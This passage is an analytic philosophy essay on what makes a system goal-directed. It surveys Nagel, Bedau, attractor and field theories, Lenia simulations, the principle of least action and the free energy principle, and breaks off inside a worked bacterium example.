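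Nagel's formal definition concerns a system S, its environment E and a state G that depends on parts A, B and C of S. The state variables A_x, B_y and C_z describe these parts, and a further variable, F_w, can describe the environment. When S is in G, a *primary variation* is a change in one variable that would take S out of G if the others stayed the same. S is directively organised towards G if, when a primary variation within a certain range occurs, other variables change in a way that keeps S in G or returns it to G. G must also be distinctive of S, not just a state S happens to be in.

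In the heated room, let G be a temperature between 16°C and 20°C. A fall from 0°C to −10°C outside is a primary variation, because with the heater stuck at 1.8 the room would cool to 8°C. Instead, the heater's output rises to 2.7 and the room stays in G. The heater can keep the room in G at any outside temperature from −20°C to 20°C. A more responsive heater, with 1.9 in place of 0.9 in the equation, could do so at outside temperatures down to −60°C. Nagel held that a system's degree of directive organisation depends on the range of primary variations it can compensate for, so the second heater makes the room more directively organised with respect to the weather.

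Nagel's example was the water content of human blood, which stays near 90 per cent. When someone drinks or sweats, the kidneys change how fast they remove water from the blood, and the muscles change how fast they release water into it.

Nagel preferred this definition to Mayr's account of goals as the work of a program, partly because nobody observes a program when judging that an animal has a goal. Okasha replies that this confuses how people can tell that something has a goal with what makes it true that it has one. Okasha seems right, since people could recognise water long before anyone knew what it was made of. Nagel has a better argument against Mayr in the knee-jerk reflex, which follows a program but which few people would call goal-directed.

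### Three replies to the marble

The marble in the bowl is both plastic and persistent, and so is a pendulum that comes back to rest after a gust of wind. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau calls the task of excluding such cases the equilibrium problem. Nagel accepted that it was a problem, because a term that applied to "well nigh all processes" would be superfluous.

One possible reply, which Tugby raises, is that the marble does have a goal, to a small degree. This fits Nagel's definition, which already allows for degrees. McShea and Babcock (2024), in *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, are suspicious of either/or questions about teleology in general. Rosenblueth and Wiener might have agreed that the marble has a goal, since Tugby notes that by 1950 they were willing to count a magnetic compass and a weighted roulette wheel as goal-directed. Suppes, in *Reflections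 on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures Teleology Revisited* (2012), quotes a 1961 passage in which Nagel observes that people before Newton regarded falling bodies and rising smoke as goal-directed. Nagel left open whether the distinction between what is goal-directed and what is not always has an objective basis.

This reply implies that goals are everywhere, which is not a serious objection, since everything has a temperature and people can still tell hot things from cold ones. The difficulty is in measuring how goal-directed a system is. Nagel's ranges can be used to rank two heaters for the same room, because one range includes the other. They do not rank a heater above a marble in a bowl, which returns to the bottom from infinitely many points, and from a greater distance if the bowl is wider. There is no obvious scale for comparing the width of a bowl with a range of outdoor temperatures.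 Bedau adds that a broken system would count as aiming at the wrong goal. The room with the stuck heater settles 18 degrees above the outside temperature whatever temperature it starts at, so by this standard that would be its goal.

Nagel replied, following Sommerhoff, that the variables must be independent. He used the example of the Watt governor, which keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. Two weighted arms spin with the engine and swing outwards as it speeds up, which partly closes the steam valve. When the governor is not connected to the engine, any spread of the arms is compatible with any engine speed. One depends on the other only because of the way people have connected the parts. With the marble, by contrast, the laws of motion already determine how hard gravity pulls it back from any given point.

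Bedau tries several ways of making this requirement precise and finds that each of them fails:

- At least two independent variables must govern the system. A pendulum on a rubber band, which lengthens and shortens with the local temperature, meets this condition.
- At least two independent forces must restore the goal. Putting a magnet under a pendulum with a steel bob meets this one.
- The disturbing forces must be independent of the restoring forces. This excludes the marble, but also the kidneys and the governor, because a working system matches its corrections to the disturbances.
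- The disturbing and restoring forces must be independent apart from the balance that the system itself brings about. This is closest to what Nagel wrote about the governor. But shattering the bowl also destroys the balance of forces, so the marble meets the condition.

Lifting the marble out of the bowl removes the balance as effectively as shattering the bowl, and it leaves both parts whole, as disconnecting a governor does. A defender of Nagel therefore can't use damage to the parts to distinguish the two systems. Adding complexity does not help either, because a very complicated system can still have no goal. Bedau's example is a pendulum that hangs from a balloon on a rubber band, in a chamber whose temperature depends on the traffic on the Golden Gate Bridge.

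Other writers require a negative feedback mechanism, which Tugby thinks marbles and pendulums clearly lack. This depends on what counts as feedback. Near the bottom of a round bowl, the force on the marble is roughly proportional to its distance from the bottom, just as the heater's output is proportional to the shortfall from 20°C. If control by the size of the error is all that feedback requires, the marble has it. To exclude the marble, and the room beside the tank, one has to require a separate part that detects the error and passes it on to something else. That is a reasonable requirement, but it concerns the mechanism and no longer the behaviour alone. (The heater also draws on a supply of energy, another physical difference from the marble.)

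Bedau himself replies that the marble's return to the bottom benefits nobody, whereas a woodpecker's search for grubs benefits the woodpecker and a governor benefits the people who use the engine. To support this, he imagines a creature whose sense of balance depends on an organ built like a marble in a bowl, and a person who uses a marble in a bowl to check whether a surface is steady. In both cases the marble rolls exactly as before, but its movement now benefits the creature or person, so it has a function and belongs to a system with a goal. Merely caring whether the marble returns would not give it that function or make it part of such a system.

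In Bedau's sense, something is good for a thing if it promotes interests that the thing has independently of anyone else's. Water is good for a plant, but not for the whirlpool in a draining bath, even though the whirlpool needs water to keep going. Bedau treats value as necessary but not sufficient for having a goal. He also allows that a system can meet this condition without actually being of value, if an appropriate person believed or intended that it would be, as with a torpedo that sinks before it is any use.

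These examples do not establish Bedau's view. In both, the goal belongs to the creature or the person, and the marble gains only a function. The difference may come from the creature's other goals rather than from the benefit to it. Another test case is a machine just like a homing torpedo that came together by chance on a lifeless planet and chases the sound of waterfalls. Nobody intended it or benefits from it, so on Bedau's view it has no goal. On the system view it has one, because a system's history does not matter. It is not obvious which verdict is correct.

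Value would also need an explanation. Bedau argues, plausibly, that people can investigate empirically whether a plant is flourishing. But if flourishing means achieving the plant's natural ends, the explanation is circular. Bedau is willing to accept that value and teleology may explain each other, which might still be informative but would not naturalise purpose.

### Goals that a system never reaches

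The definition includes too much, but it also has trouble with systems that clearly should count, such as the torpedo that sank short of its ship. One could count this torpedo because similar ones succeeded, and the philosopher Israel Scheffler took Braithwaite's theory to depend on such past successes. Another critic, Lowell Nissen, called theories of this kind "trial and success". But every torpedo of some type might miss, perhaps because its designers failed to damp the feedback, and each would still be directed at its target.

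Sometimes the goal involves an object that does not exist. Tugby's example is scientists searching for a nonexistent element. No causal route leads to the element, so their search cannot be plastic with respect to finding it. The 1943 definition of feedback also requires a signal from the goal to correct their course, and a nonexistent element cannot emit one.

If behaviour can have a goal it fails to reach, the same behaviour may fit several goals. Scheffler imagined a cat crouching at a mousehole from which nothing emerges. Its crouching fits the goal of catching a mouse, but also other goals. Tugby describes his baby son crying at night while his parents slept through it. The baby may have wanted milk, play or a cuddle. For most theories, the only problem would be finding out which he wanted. But if the goal consists in the pattern of behaviour, there may be no fact about which he wanted,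 because the pattern fits all of them equally well.

An intention would settle the matter, but intentions are a sort of goal, and the aim was to explain goals without presupposing them. A designer's intentions also may not match what the machine does. Rosenblueth and Wiener pointed out that a weapon might pursue people its maker never meant it to harm.

### What the dog would have done

An obvious way to repair the account is to include what the system would have done in other circumstances. Nagel sometimes did this, for example when he described how the kidneys would have worked if the blood had contained more water. In Scheffler's example, a dog trapped in a cave paws at the door, which never opens. On the repaired account, the dog's goal was still to get out, because it would have left if the door had opened in any of various ways.

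Nissen objected that such conditionals do not always match the goal. In Tugby's version, it is freezing outside. If the door opened, the dog would feel the cold and decide to stay in the cave. The conditional is then false, although the dog was trying to get out. Nissen also described a person who wants to unlock a door but would give up at the sight of an intimidating lock.

Adding "provided the dog's goal does not change" uses the notion of a goal, which the account is supposed to explain. "In ideal conditions" has the same fault, since ideal conditions are those in which nothing changes or thwarts the dog's goal. The philosopher Andrew Woodfield considered a proviso that no obstacles are present, but a complete list of obstacles would never end. If an obstacle is anything that keeps the dog in the cave, the account amounts to the claim that the dog would get out unless something stopped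 it, which is also true of the stones in the cave.

A more promising repair comes from work on dispositions such as fragility. One might define a live wire as one from which current would flow if a conductor touched it. C. B. Martin imagined a device that cuts the power at the instant of contact, so that the wire is live beforehand but no current would flow if a conductor touched it. David Lewis answered that the definition should also suppose that the wire keeps, for long enough, the internal property that makes it live. In the same way, one could suppose that the state of the dog's brain stays fixed for long enough while the door opens. This deals with the cold air, and it need not mention a goal if someone can describe the brain state in physical terms.

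Tugby argues that other counterexamples remain. Boron rods can prevent a chain reaction in a pile of uranium without removing its disposition to react. Unusual shadows might make a bird of prey miss every time, without changing anything about the bird. If we hold the animal's inner state fixed, we can also end up attributing too many goals to it. Scheffler pointed out that the cat at the mousehole would go after a bowl of cream if one appeared, although it was not waiting for cream. The homing torpedo would also chase any source of suitable noise, even if no ship was making it.

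He also asks what makes the conditionals true. If the dog would leave *because* it wants to get out, then its goal explains the conditional and cannot consist in it. This objection is serious for the dog, since nobody can yet describe the relevant state of its brain except as wanting to get out. It has much less force against the thermostat. The sensor, the heater and the walls make it true that the room would settle at 17°C if it were −10°C outside, and an engineer can explain this without mentioning a goal. It remains unclear why the goal should be 20°C when the room hardly ever settles at that temperature. Some theorists answer that an inner representation, such as the position of the dial, fixes the goal.

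Tugby takes these failures as a reason to consider whether having a goal is an irreducible property, as some philosophers now believe dispositions are. But the comparison with dispositions also supports a more modest conclusion, that a goal might depend entirely on how a system's parts work together even if no set of conditionals defines it. Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of fragility in terms of what would happen to a glass, yet the bonds between the glass's atoms explain why it breaks.

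## Goals as attractors of a dynamical system

If having a goal depends on how a system's parts work together, a theory of goals needs a way to describe how they work without mentioning the goal. Dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of things that change according to fixed rules, provides one. It represents a system by its *state*, a list of numbers that determines what the system will do next. For the marble in the bowl, these numbers are its position and velocity. The *state space* is the set of all the states the system could be in, and as the system changes, its state traces a path through this space.

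An attractor is a state, or a set of states, towards which the system moves from every starting point in some region. That region is its basin of attraction. A system described by a single number, x, is enough to illustrate both. Suppose that x changes at the rate

dx/dt = x − x³

The rate is zero at −1, 0 and +1. If x starts at 0.1, it rises slowly, then faster, passes 0.9 after about three units of time and levels off at +1. If it starts at −0.1, it follows the mirror image of this path to −1. If it starts at 2, it falls to +1. So every positive number is in the basin of +1, and every negative number is in the basin of −1. At exactly 0, x would stay put, but the slightest push would send it toward +1 or −1, so 0 is the boundary between the basins and not an attractor.

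An attractor can also be a repeating cycle or a range of states. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Goal-directedness*, an encyclopedia entry by Francis Heylighen and Cliff Joslyn, gives the example of human body temperature, which has to stay between about 35°C and 40°C. The entry also covers moving targets. If the goal is defined by the distance between a missile and a plane, the target distance can stay the same while the missile's position changes.

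### Heylighen's proposal

*The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness* (Heylighen, 2023) proposes that a goal is a far-from-equilibrium attractor of a dynamical system. It argues that this explains the features other writers had used to define goal-directedness, including plasticity, persistence and negative feedback.

The system described by the equation above is plastic with respect to +1 because it reaches +1 from any positive number. It is persistent because it returns to +1 after a push to 0.2, but only up to a point, since a push to −0.2 crosses the boundary and the system ends at −1. Close to +1, the equation has the form of negative feedback. If e is the small gap between x and 1, then e changes at a rate of about −2e, so the correction is proportional to the error, as it was for the heater and the thermostat.

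The marble also has all of these features, so Heylighen requires the attractor to be far from equilibrium. A system is in thermodynamic equilibrium when nothing flows through it and it has no tendency to change. A system far from equilibrium keeps its form only while energy or matter flows through it. The marble can stay at the bottom of the bowl without a supply of energy, but a bacterium with nothing to consume eventually falls apart.

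*Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (Cool, Hartl and colleagues, 2026) quotes Heylighen's reason for the restriction, that a ball returning to the bottom of a bowl does not show "what we would intuitively see as goal-directedness". This reports the intuition without explaining it. The encyclopedia entry gives a better argument, that a merely stable system returns to its resting state without doing any work, while a goal-directed one must intervene to hold a state that would not otherwise be an equilibrium. *Contextual emergence of intentionality* (2014) adds that the only desire anyone could ascribe to a system in equilibrium is to stay as it is, which predicts very little.

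The energy condition excludes the marble, but nothing in the mathematics of attractors requires it. *About the oscillatory possibilities of the dynamical systems* (2009) finds "absolutely no reason" within dynamical theory to distinguish a resting point at thermodynamic equilibrium from one far from it. The condition also admits some doubtful cases, such as the room beside the tank of warm water. That room has no sensor or heater, but it passes heat steadily from the tank to the cold air outside and is exactly as many degrees out of equilibrium as the room with the thermostat. *Contextual emergence of intentionality* would exclude it by also requiring nonlinearity, because linear systems can do little except settle down or oscillate. But the same linear equation describes both rooms, so the requirement also excludes the room with the thermostat.

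Whirlpools are a harder case, because they are nonlinear and re-form after a disturbance. Deacon and García-Valdecasas discuss them together with the hexagonal cells that appear in a pan of heated oil. Both are orderly, last only while something outside drives them, and help to use up whatever drives them, as a whirlpool does when it empties the bath. García-Valdecasas (2021), in *On the naturalisation of teleology*, concludes that dynamics far from equilibrium is not teleological in itself, because nothing in it acts for anyone's benefit. Heylighen could reply that whirlpools are not resilient enough to count as goal-directed. His own model of the first goal-directed systems is a network of chemical reactions that maintains itself, which requires much more than an attractor and a supply of energy.

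### Where the differences between starting points go

Attractors seem to conflict with basic physics. Near +1, the gap between two values of x halves about every 0.35 units of time, so a whole interval of starting points shrinks towards a single point. The mechanics of a closed system never allows this. Let q be a particle's position, p its momentum and H the total energy. The laws of motion are

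dq/dt = ∂H/∂p and dp/dt = −∂H/∂q

A small region of states expands or shrinks at a rate given by the derivative of the first expression with respect to q plus the derivative of the second with respect to p. These terms, ∂²H/∂q∂p and −∂²H/∂p∂q, cancel, so the region can stretch and fold, but its volume stays the same. This result, Liouville's theorem, holds for any number of particles. An isolated marble without friction would therefore have no attractor and would roll back and forth forever.

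A real marble comes to rest because it is not a closed system. Friction consists of countless collisions with the molecules of the bowl and the air. Whether the marble is released from the left side or the right, it ends up in the same place, but the molecules end up moving differently. The difference between the two starts has passed into the marble's surroundings, so the range of possible states has shrunk only for the marble, not for the marble and its surroundings together.

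*The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* (Samengo, 2017) bases its account of goals on the observation that a goal-directed process takes many possible starting states to one or a few end states. When a cell copies its DNA, for example, the building blocks can start almost anywhere in the surrounding fluid, but they end up in one particular sequence. This lowers their entropy, which here measures how many arrangements they might be in. Since the underlying laws are reversible, the information about where each block began must have gone somewhere else. It goes first into the shapes of the enzymes that do the copying, which must then pass it on before they can copy anything more.

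The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing such information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat per bit, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Whether the marble came from the left or the right is one bit. Which of eight equally likely places it came from is three bits, so erasing that information releases at least 8.6 × 10⁻²¹ joules. These amounts are tiny even for a bacterium. One molecule of ATP, the fuel for most of a cell's work, releases enough energy to erase roughly thirty bits.

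So a system can converge only if its surroundings can absorb the differences between its starting states. This removes the apparent conflict with mechanics, but it doesn't distinguish the torpedo from the marble, since both need such surroundings.

### Where the agent ends

Samengo draws a more radical conclusion from Maxwell's demon, a creature that the physicist James Clerk Maxwell imagined in the nineteenth century. In her version, gas fills two chambers joined by a small hole with a sliding door. The demon opens the door for molecules coming from the right and closes it to molecules coming from the left. Eventually all the gas is in the left chamber, wherever its molecules started. Anyone who watched only the gas could accurately say that it "wants" to shrink.

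The demon has to record where each molecule was. Charles Bennett showed that it could do this with almost no energy if its memory started out blank, although clearing the memory afterwards would require the energy Landauer calculated. The information that the gas has lost is therefore in the demon's memory. The gas alone loses entropy and seems to have a goal, but if the system also includes the demon and its memory, the entropy stays constant and the goal disappears. Samengo infers that whether a physical system has a goal depends on where an observer draws the agent's boundary, and that purposeful agents "do not exist per se".

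Her argument establishes less than this, because although we choose where to draw the boundary, whether the entropy inside it falls is a fact about the gas. Similarly, a country's population depends on where its border runs, but the number of people living inside a given border is a fact. Some boundaries are also less arbitrary than others, such as a bacterium's membrane or a torpedo's hull.

The example also raises a problem for Samengo's own criterion, that someone can ascribe a goal to a system whenever its entropy falls. Hot iron loses entropy as it cools, so by this criterion it could have the goal of reaching room temperature. Samengo replies that people ascribe goals only where doing so lets them make accurate predictions with little effort. If the demon sorted only on weekdays, for instance, ascribing the goal of shrinking to the gas would predict its behavior less well. But even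 when the prediction is perfect, the gas seems to be the wrong place for the goal, because the demon does the sorting that makes the gas converge. Likewise, when a thermostat makes a room's temperature converge, the goal, if there is one, belongs to the thermostat.

### Fields that direct smaller things

A system's attractor describes where the system ends up, but not what steers it there. McShea (2012), in *Upper-directed systems*, argues that all seemingly goal-directed systems share one physical organisation, in which a small entity moves within a larger structure that directs it. He applies this to animals looking for food, thermostats, torpedoes, developing embryos, people and even evolution.

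Babcock and McShea call the larger structure a field and the theory field theory. A field is any physical structure that extends over an area and influences smaller things at every point within it. The bacterium's field is the nutrient spreading through the water. The bacterium can head for food from many places because the nutrient gradient is present in all of them. If a grain of sand knocks it off course, the gradient can redirect it from its new position. McShea gives a similar explanation of how cells in an embryo migrate to the right place, guided by chemical gradients or by patterns of gene activity. He argues that the apparent influence of a future state is the influence of something large in space. Babcock and McShea therefore treat plasticity and persistence as symptoms of goal-directedness, whereas Nagel used them to define it.

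They also hold that the direction always comes from outside the entity. They point out that nothing inside the bacterium contains the information about where the food is. That is true, but the gradient supplies only a direction in space, and the cell's machinery determines whether the bacterium follows or avoids it. *E. coli* swims up gradients of some chemicals and down gradients of others, depending on its receptors and how they connect to its motors. Babcock and McShea accept that this machinery is crucial. They also allow that an organism can contain fields of its own, such as a hormone that circulates through the body and acts on many organs at once.

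Critics usually complain that field theory counts too many things as goal-directed. Babcock and McShea count gravity as a field that directs a billiard ball into a pocket, and by the same reasoning it directs the marble to the bottom of the bowl. García-Valdecasas (2025), in *Living systems are targeted*, objects that the theory ignores the difference between "terminal" processes, which follow the general tendency of entropy to increase, and "targeted" processes, which use that tendency to stay away from equilibrium.

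Deacon and García-Valdecasas illustrate the distinction with everyday cases. Sugar spreads through tea until it is evenly mixed, and frozen food thaws until it is as warm as the kitchen. These changes stop because they can go no further, and nothing would count as their failing. By contrast, someone who puts on a coat does work to slow the loss of heat. A targeted process does not have to end in a state of low entropy. Stirring the tea speeds up a terminal process, but the stirring is still targeted because it changes what would otherwise have happened.

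This describes well how the marble differs from the person in the coat, but it is less clear that it explains the difference. A falling rock that blocks a stream also does work and changes what would have happened, so the distinction depends on an organised system doing work to bring about a particular result. Deacon and García-Valdecasas make this point when they require the end to depend on conditions that the system itself produces. Defenders of field theory may accept that the marble is teleological. McShea and Babcock reject the rule that only living things can be teleological, and a theory of what steers things need not exclude simple cases. But field theory would then leave the intuitive difference between the marble and the bacterium unexplained.

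*Mind Everywhere*, a defence of mental language in biology, makes the opposite complaint, that fields explain too little. It argues that neither fields nor genetic programs adequately account for experiments in which researchers change how tissues develop by manipulating the electrical networks connecting cells.

### A simulated world without energy

Cool and colleagues tested the idea of goals as attractors in Lenia, a simulated grid of cells that each have a value between 0 and 1. At every step, each cell takes a weighted average of the values around it, and a fixed rule converts that average into a rise or fall in the cell's own value. Nothing in the rules corresponds to energy. Some starting patterns, which researchers call creatures, hold their shape as they move across the grid.

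The researchers blocked out regions of the grid, so cells near a region had to compute their averages using only cells outside it. This disturbed any creature that came close and could destroy it. They placed four kinds of creature in ten such environments, starting each kind at the centre and facing in each of 360 directions.

Three of the four kinds tended to turn away from the blocked regions, although nobody had designed them to. One, Orbium, glided straight until it came within range of a blocked region, then veered off more sharply the closer it got. Another sometimes collapsed into a pulsing shape and re-emerged travelling the opposite way. The third often skirted the edge. The fourth kind usually died on contact. Cool and colleagues named the avoidance agnosiophobia, or fear of the unknown, but they attribute it to the dynamics that preserve a creature's shape, not to any representation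 of danger.

To find out how this worked, they blocked a three-by-three square of cells at each point of each creature's body in turn. A block on the right flank generally made the creature turn left, and vice versa. The creature recovered quickly from small disturbances and hardly changed direction. It made large turns only when it became badly distorted and took a long time to recover. The spots where a block caused these large turns were next to spots where a block was fatal.

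Cool and colleagues explain these results in terms of attractors. Each creature's attractor is its characteristic shape, in any position and facing any direction, so a disturbed creature can recover its shape but face a new direction. The biggest turns come from disturbances that take it close to the edge of its basin of attraction. The fourth kind of creature could also have faced any direction, but a block almost anywhere along its front pushed it straight out of the basin.

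Lenia's creatures meet many of the usual criteria for goal-directedness, but they have no energy, so they fail Heylighen's condition that a goal-directed system be far from equilibrium. Cool and colleagues suggest dropping the condition and measuring goal-directedness only by the geometry of attractors and basins, which would put people, Lenia's creatures and the ball in the bowl on one scale. They leave open whether such a measure is possible, and their evidence comes from four creatures and one kind of disturbance.

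A defender of Heylighen can't appeal to the electricity used by the computer running Lenia to explain why the creatures are more goal-directed than a marble in a bowl, because simulating the marble would use electricity too. A better defence would be to deny that the creatures have goals at all. They happen to turn away from danger, and as the researchers note, this could have been otherwise.

Lenia also differs from the physical world in that its rule can turn many different grids into the same grid. The differences between starting points then vanish without any surroundings to absorb them, although the computer still has to get rid of them as heat. This suggests that organisms need a flow of energy to pursue goals under actual physical law, but that this flow is not part of what having a goal is. If so, Heylighen needs another reason to exclude the marble.

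### Unreached, finished and harmful ends

The torpedo that ran out of power just short of its ship is a problem for any account of goals based on attractors. If its state includes the charge left in its battery, its path through state space led to the seabed from the moment it set off, so the seabed was its attractor. If the state leaves out the charge, the path led to the ship. The account therefore gives the right goal only if we choose the right variables, and the obvious reason for leaving out the charge is that the torpedo was supposed to hit the ship. Scientists looking for an element that doesn't exist pose a harder problem, because no choice of variables gives them an attractor where they find it.

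The attractor view also has difficulty with goals that an agent completes. *Laws, Causation and Dynamics at Different Levels* (2014) states the view formally and requires that an individual who reaches its goal stays there forever. This suits body temperature but not catching a bus, since the passenger later gets off. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, treat goals as transient attractors, which could appear when a person becomes hungry and disappear once she has eaten. This helps with completed goals, but it helps with failed ones only if something makes it true that the attractor existed even though the person never reached it. As the dog in the cave showed, what would have happened in other circumstances is an unreliable guide to whether it did.

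Some behaviour also moves away from its goal for a while. *Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems* argues that a goal-directed system can go uphill to reach a lower point later, whereas a marble just rolls to the nearest low point. The more the system knows about the world, the longer the detours it can make. An attractor can accommodate this if the state includes the animal's memory, since the whole state may be approaching the attractor while the animal walks away from its food. But most of the explanation then comes from the memory rather than the attractor.

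Which attractor a system is heading for also depends on how long one watches. Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, note that a cheetah's goal can be described equally legitimately as catching prey or producing offspring. Over a still longer period, every cheetah dies, whatever its starting point and whatever disturbs it, so death has a larger basin than any other attractor in its life. Heylighen's energy condition helps exclude death as a goal, because a dead body is moving toward equilibrium.

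The condition doesn't exclude harmful attractors that depend on a supply of energy. In ventricular fibrillation, the heart muscle quivers instead of beating. The quivering can sustain itself while the cells have fuel, and restoring the normal rhythm often takes an electric shock. Both rhythms are stable patterns far from equilibrium, but only the normal one is good for the patient, and the dynamics need not show which one that is. For example, in the equation dx/dt = x − x³, the attractors at +1 and −1 are mirror images, and either could represent health.

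Several writers therefore add a standard based on viability. *A Matter of Time* (2026) describes goal-directedness as a tendency to maintain, recover or generate the conditions that keep an organisation viable. *Bridging the Gap* (2025) requires a system far from equilibrium to gather information about its surroundings and use it to control its own viability. Either standard would rule out fibrillation. But both rely on viability to separate goals from other attractors, and this rules out too much. Someone on hunger strike for a political cause pursues a goal by moving steadily away from the states in which she could survive.

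## Whether the minimum principles of physics amount to goals

A particle moving without friction has no attractor, yet physicists can describe its motion in a way that looks more purposive than motion toward any attractor. With Newton's laws, they take the particle's position and velocity at one moment and calculate its acceleration from the forces on it. With the principle of least action, they take a starting point, an end point and the time between them, and find the path that minimizes a quantity called the action, which resembles planning a route to a destination.

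The idea came from optics. In 1662 Pierre de Fermat showed that light passing from air into water takes the quickest path. *The principle of least action and teleological explanation in physics* (Glick, 2023) repeats the physicist Richard Feynman's comparison with a lifeguard, who reaches a swimmer soonest by running further along the beach and swimming less. The lifeguard can see the swimmer, but Feynman asked how light could find its quickest path: "Does it smell the nearby paths, and check them against each other?"

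Pierre Maupertuis extended the idea to moving bodies in the 1740s. As Veldman explains in *Mathematizing Metaphysics* (2023), Maupertuis multiplied mass by speed by distance and added up the results along the path. He called the total "the true expense of Nature" and believed that the Creator kept it low. The modern version adds up kinetic energy minus potential energy over time.

### A free particle

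Suppose that a particle of mass m, with no forces on it, travels a distance L in a time T. Its potential energy is zero, so its action is the total of ½mv² over the journey. Compare the paths

x(t) = Lt/T + a sin(πt/T)

Each of them leaves 0 at the start and arrives at L at time T. The number a is how far the particle is ahead of a steady traveller halfway through. Its velocity is L/T + (aπ/T) cos(πt/T). When one squares this and adds it up, the cross term vanishes, because the particle gains as much speed in the first half as it loses in the second. The squared cosine averages ½, which leaves

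action = mL²/(2T) + ma²π²/(4T)

The second term is zero when a = 0 and positive otherwise, so the straight path at constant speed has the least action. For a mass of 2 kg that covers 10 metres in 5 seconds, the action is 20 joule-seconds at constant speed and 20.99 if a is 1 metre. Other deviations also raise the action, because they are all sums of sine waves and each wave raises it. *When action is not least* (Gray and Taylor, 2007) derives a formula for a particle on a spring that implies this result for each wave when the spring is removed.

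Newton's second law gives the same path without using the destination. A particle with no force on it does not accelerate. On the paths above, the acceleration is −(aπ²/T²) sin(πt/T), which is zero throughout only if a = 0. A particle that starts at speed L/T therefore keeps that speed from each moment to the next and, as a result, is at L at time T.

### From least action to purpose

Someone who sees purpose here could argue as follows:

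1. Of all the paths from its starting point to its end point in the given time, a body follows the one with the least action.
2. This explains why it follows that path.
3. The explanation depends on where the body ends up, and on a comparison with paths it never takes.
4. An explanation of that kind, on which a process is the best way to its end, is teleological.
5. So every moving body has an end.

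The first premise is false. Consider a weight on a spring that takes a time T₀ for one full oscillation. Adding the same deviation to its true path changes the action by

(ma²π²/4) × (1/T − 4T/T₀²)

This is positive for journeys shorter than half an oscillation and negative for longer ones. If T₀ is 2 seconds and the journey lasts 1.5, a deviation in the shape of one half-wave lowers the action, while a deviation with two half-waves raises it. In every case the action is stationary, meaning that a very small deviation makes almost no difference to it. Gray and Taylor show that the action is never a maximum, because fast, tiny wiggles always add kinetic energy while hardly changing the potential energy. Many writers, including Glick, mistakenly say that it may be.

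D'Alembert and d'Arcy raised the problem in the 1750s, using concave mirrors as a counterexample. If a lamp and an eye are at opposite points on the rim of a hemispherical mirror with a radius of 1 metre, light that bounces off the very bottom travels 2.83 metres, although a bounce a third of the way up the side towards the eye would shorten the trip to 2.73 metres. Veldman argues that this counterexample was not enough to defeat Maupertuis, who could have said that nature prefers a minimum wherever the geometry allows one. But Maupertuis also needed three different principles for light, collisions and bodies at rest. His ally Leonhard Euler tried to prove two of them equivalent by assuming that nature intends to be sparing. The proof came out with the wrong sign, and Euler then wrote that the difference between a maximum and a minimum did not matter to nature.

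One objection to the second premise is that the principle and the ordinary laws of motion are two formulations of the same physics. *Between Laws and Models* notes that the calculus of variations turns such a principle into equivalent differential equations, which suggest efficient causes at least as strongly as the principle suggests final ones. Nor does the principle need a distant end point. Gray and Taylor point out that a path obeys the laws of motion exactly when the action is a minimum on every short enough piece of it, and a piece can last a microsecond. In *Principle of Least Action as Interpreted by Nature and by the Observer*, Gondran and Gondran (2012) distinguish two kinds of action. One depends on the final position, and they regard it as a tool for an observer to work out afterwards where a particle went. The other needs only initial conditions, and they think this is the one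 nature uses.

The step to the conclusion fails too, because nothing corrects for disturbances. If something halves the speed of the 2 kg mass midway, it will be at 7.5 metres after 5 seconds instead of 10. The principle then applies just as well to the path that leads to 7.5 metres. The 10-metre mark was special only because someone chose it for the calculation. If a body's end is defined as wherever it goes, the body cannot fail to reach it in the way a torpedo can fail to hit its ship.

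### The case for taking the principle seriously

Newton's laws and the principle of least action can each be derived from the other, so their equivalence does not show that the laws explain the principle rather than the reverse. Glick argues that the principle may be a constraint on what the laws of motion could be, as some philosophers think conservation of energy is. The principle still held when relativity replaced Newton's laws, which led Max Planck to rank it above all other physical laws. *Metaphysics of the Principle of Least Action* (2015) also takes seriously the idea that the paths a body does not take are real possibilities, not just a device for calculation.

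Quantum mechanics seems to explain the principle without purpose. In Feynman's formulation, every path contributes to the probability that a particle arrives somewhere. One can picture each contribution as a clock hand whose angle is the action divided by the reduced Planck constant (about 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds). For the 2 kg mass, paths that stray from the straight path by much more than 10⁻¹⁷ metres have hands that point in all directions and cancel. The philosopher Yemima Ben-Menahem concluded that this completely defeats the teleological interpretation. Glick disagrees, arguing that the contributions are not waves in ordinary space, so they do not supply a causal mechanism, and that a principle that follows from a deeper theory can still describe something real.

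A defender of purpose could then say that a body's goal is the stationary action of its whole path, not its final position. Glick is open to calling this teleology, but he sees no sense in which a stationary action is best and prefers to call it a constraint. On the defender's view, the laws themselves might be irreducibly teleological, but that would not make the ship the torpedo's goal, because a torpedo that hits its ship, one that sinks and a falling stone all satisfy the constraint equally well.

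### The free energy principle

The free energy principle began in neuroscience as an account of the brain, and its defenders now apply it to almost anything that persists. In *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) ask, "if things exist, what must they do?" They compare the free energy principle to the principle of least action, and say that as mathematics it cannot be falsified, though a particular model built with it can.

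Variational free energy is a quantity from statistics, distinct from the free energy of thermodynamics. Beni and Friston (2024), in *Carving teleology at its joints*, define it as

F = −log P(o | m) + KL[Q(s) ‖ P(s | o, m)]

Here o is what a system's senses register, s is the state of its surroundings, and m is a model that assigns probabilities to both. The first term, called surprisal, is high when the model assigns o a low probability. Q is the system's current estimate of s. The KL term measures how far Q is from the estimate that Bayes's rule would give, and is zero when the two agree.

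Suppose a bacterium's model gives a probability of 0.9 that food is near. Its receptor fires with probability 0.8 if food is near and 0.2 if it isn't, so the model gives a probability of 0.74 that the receptor fires and 0.26 that it stays silent. The receptor is now silent.

| Situation | Estimate that food is near | Surprisal | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receptor silent, estimate not yet revised | 0.90 | 1.35 | 1.47 |
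| Receptor silent, estimate revised | 0.69 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| Bacterium has moved, receptor fires, estimate revised | 0.97 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

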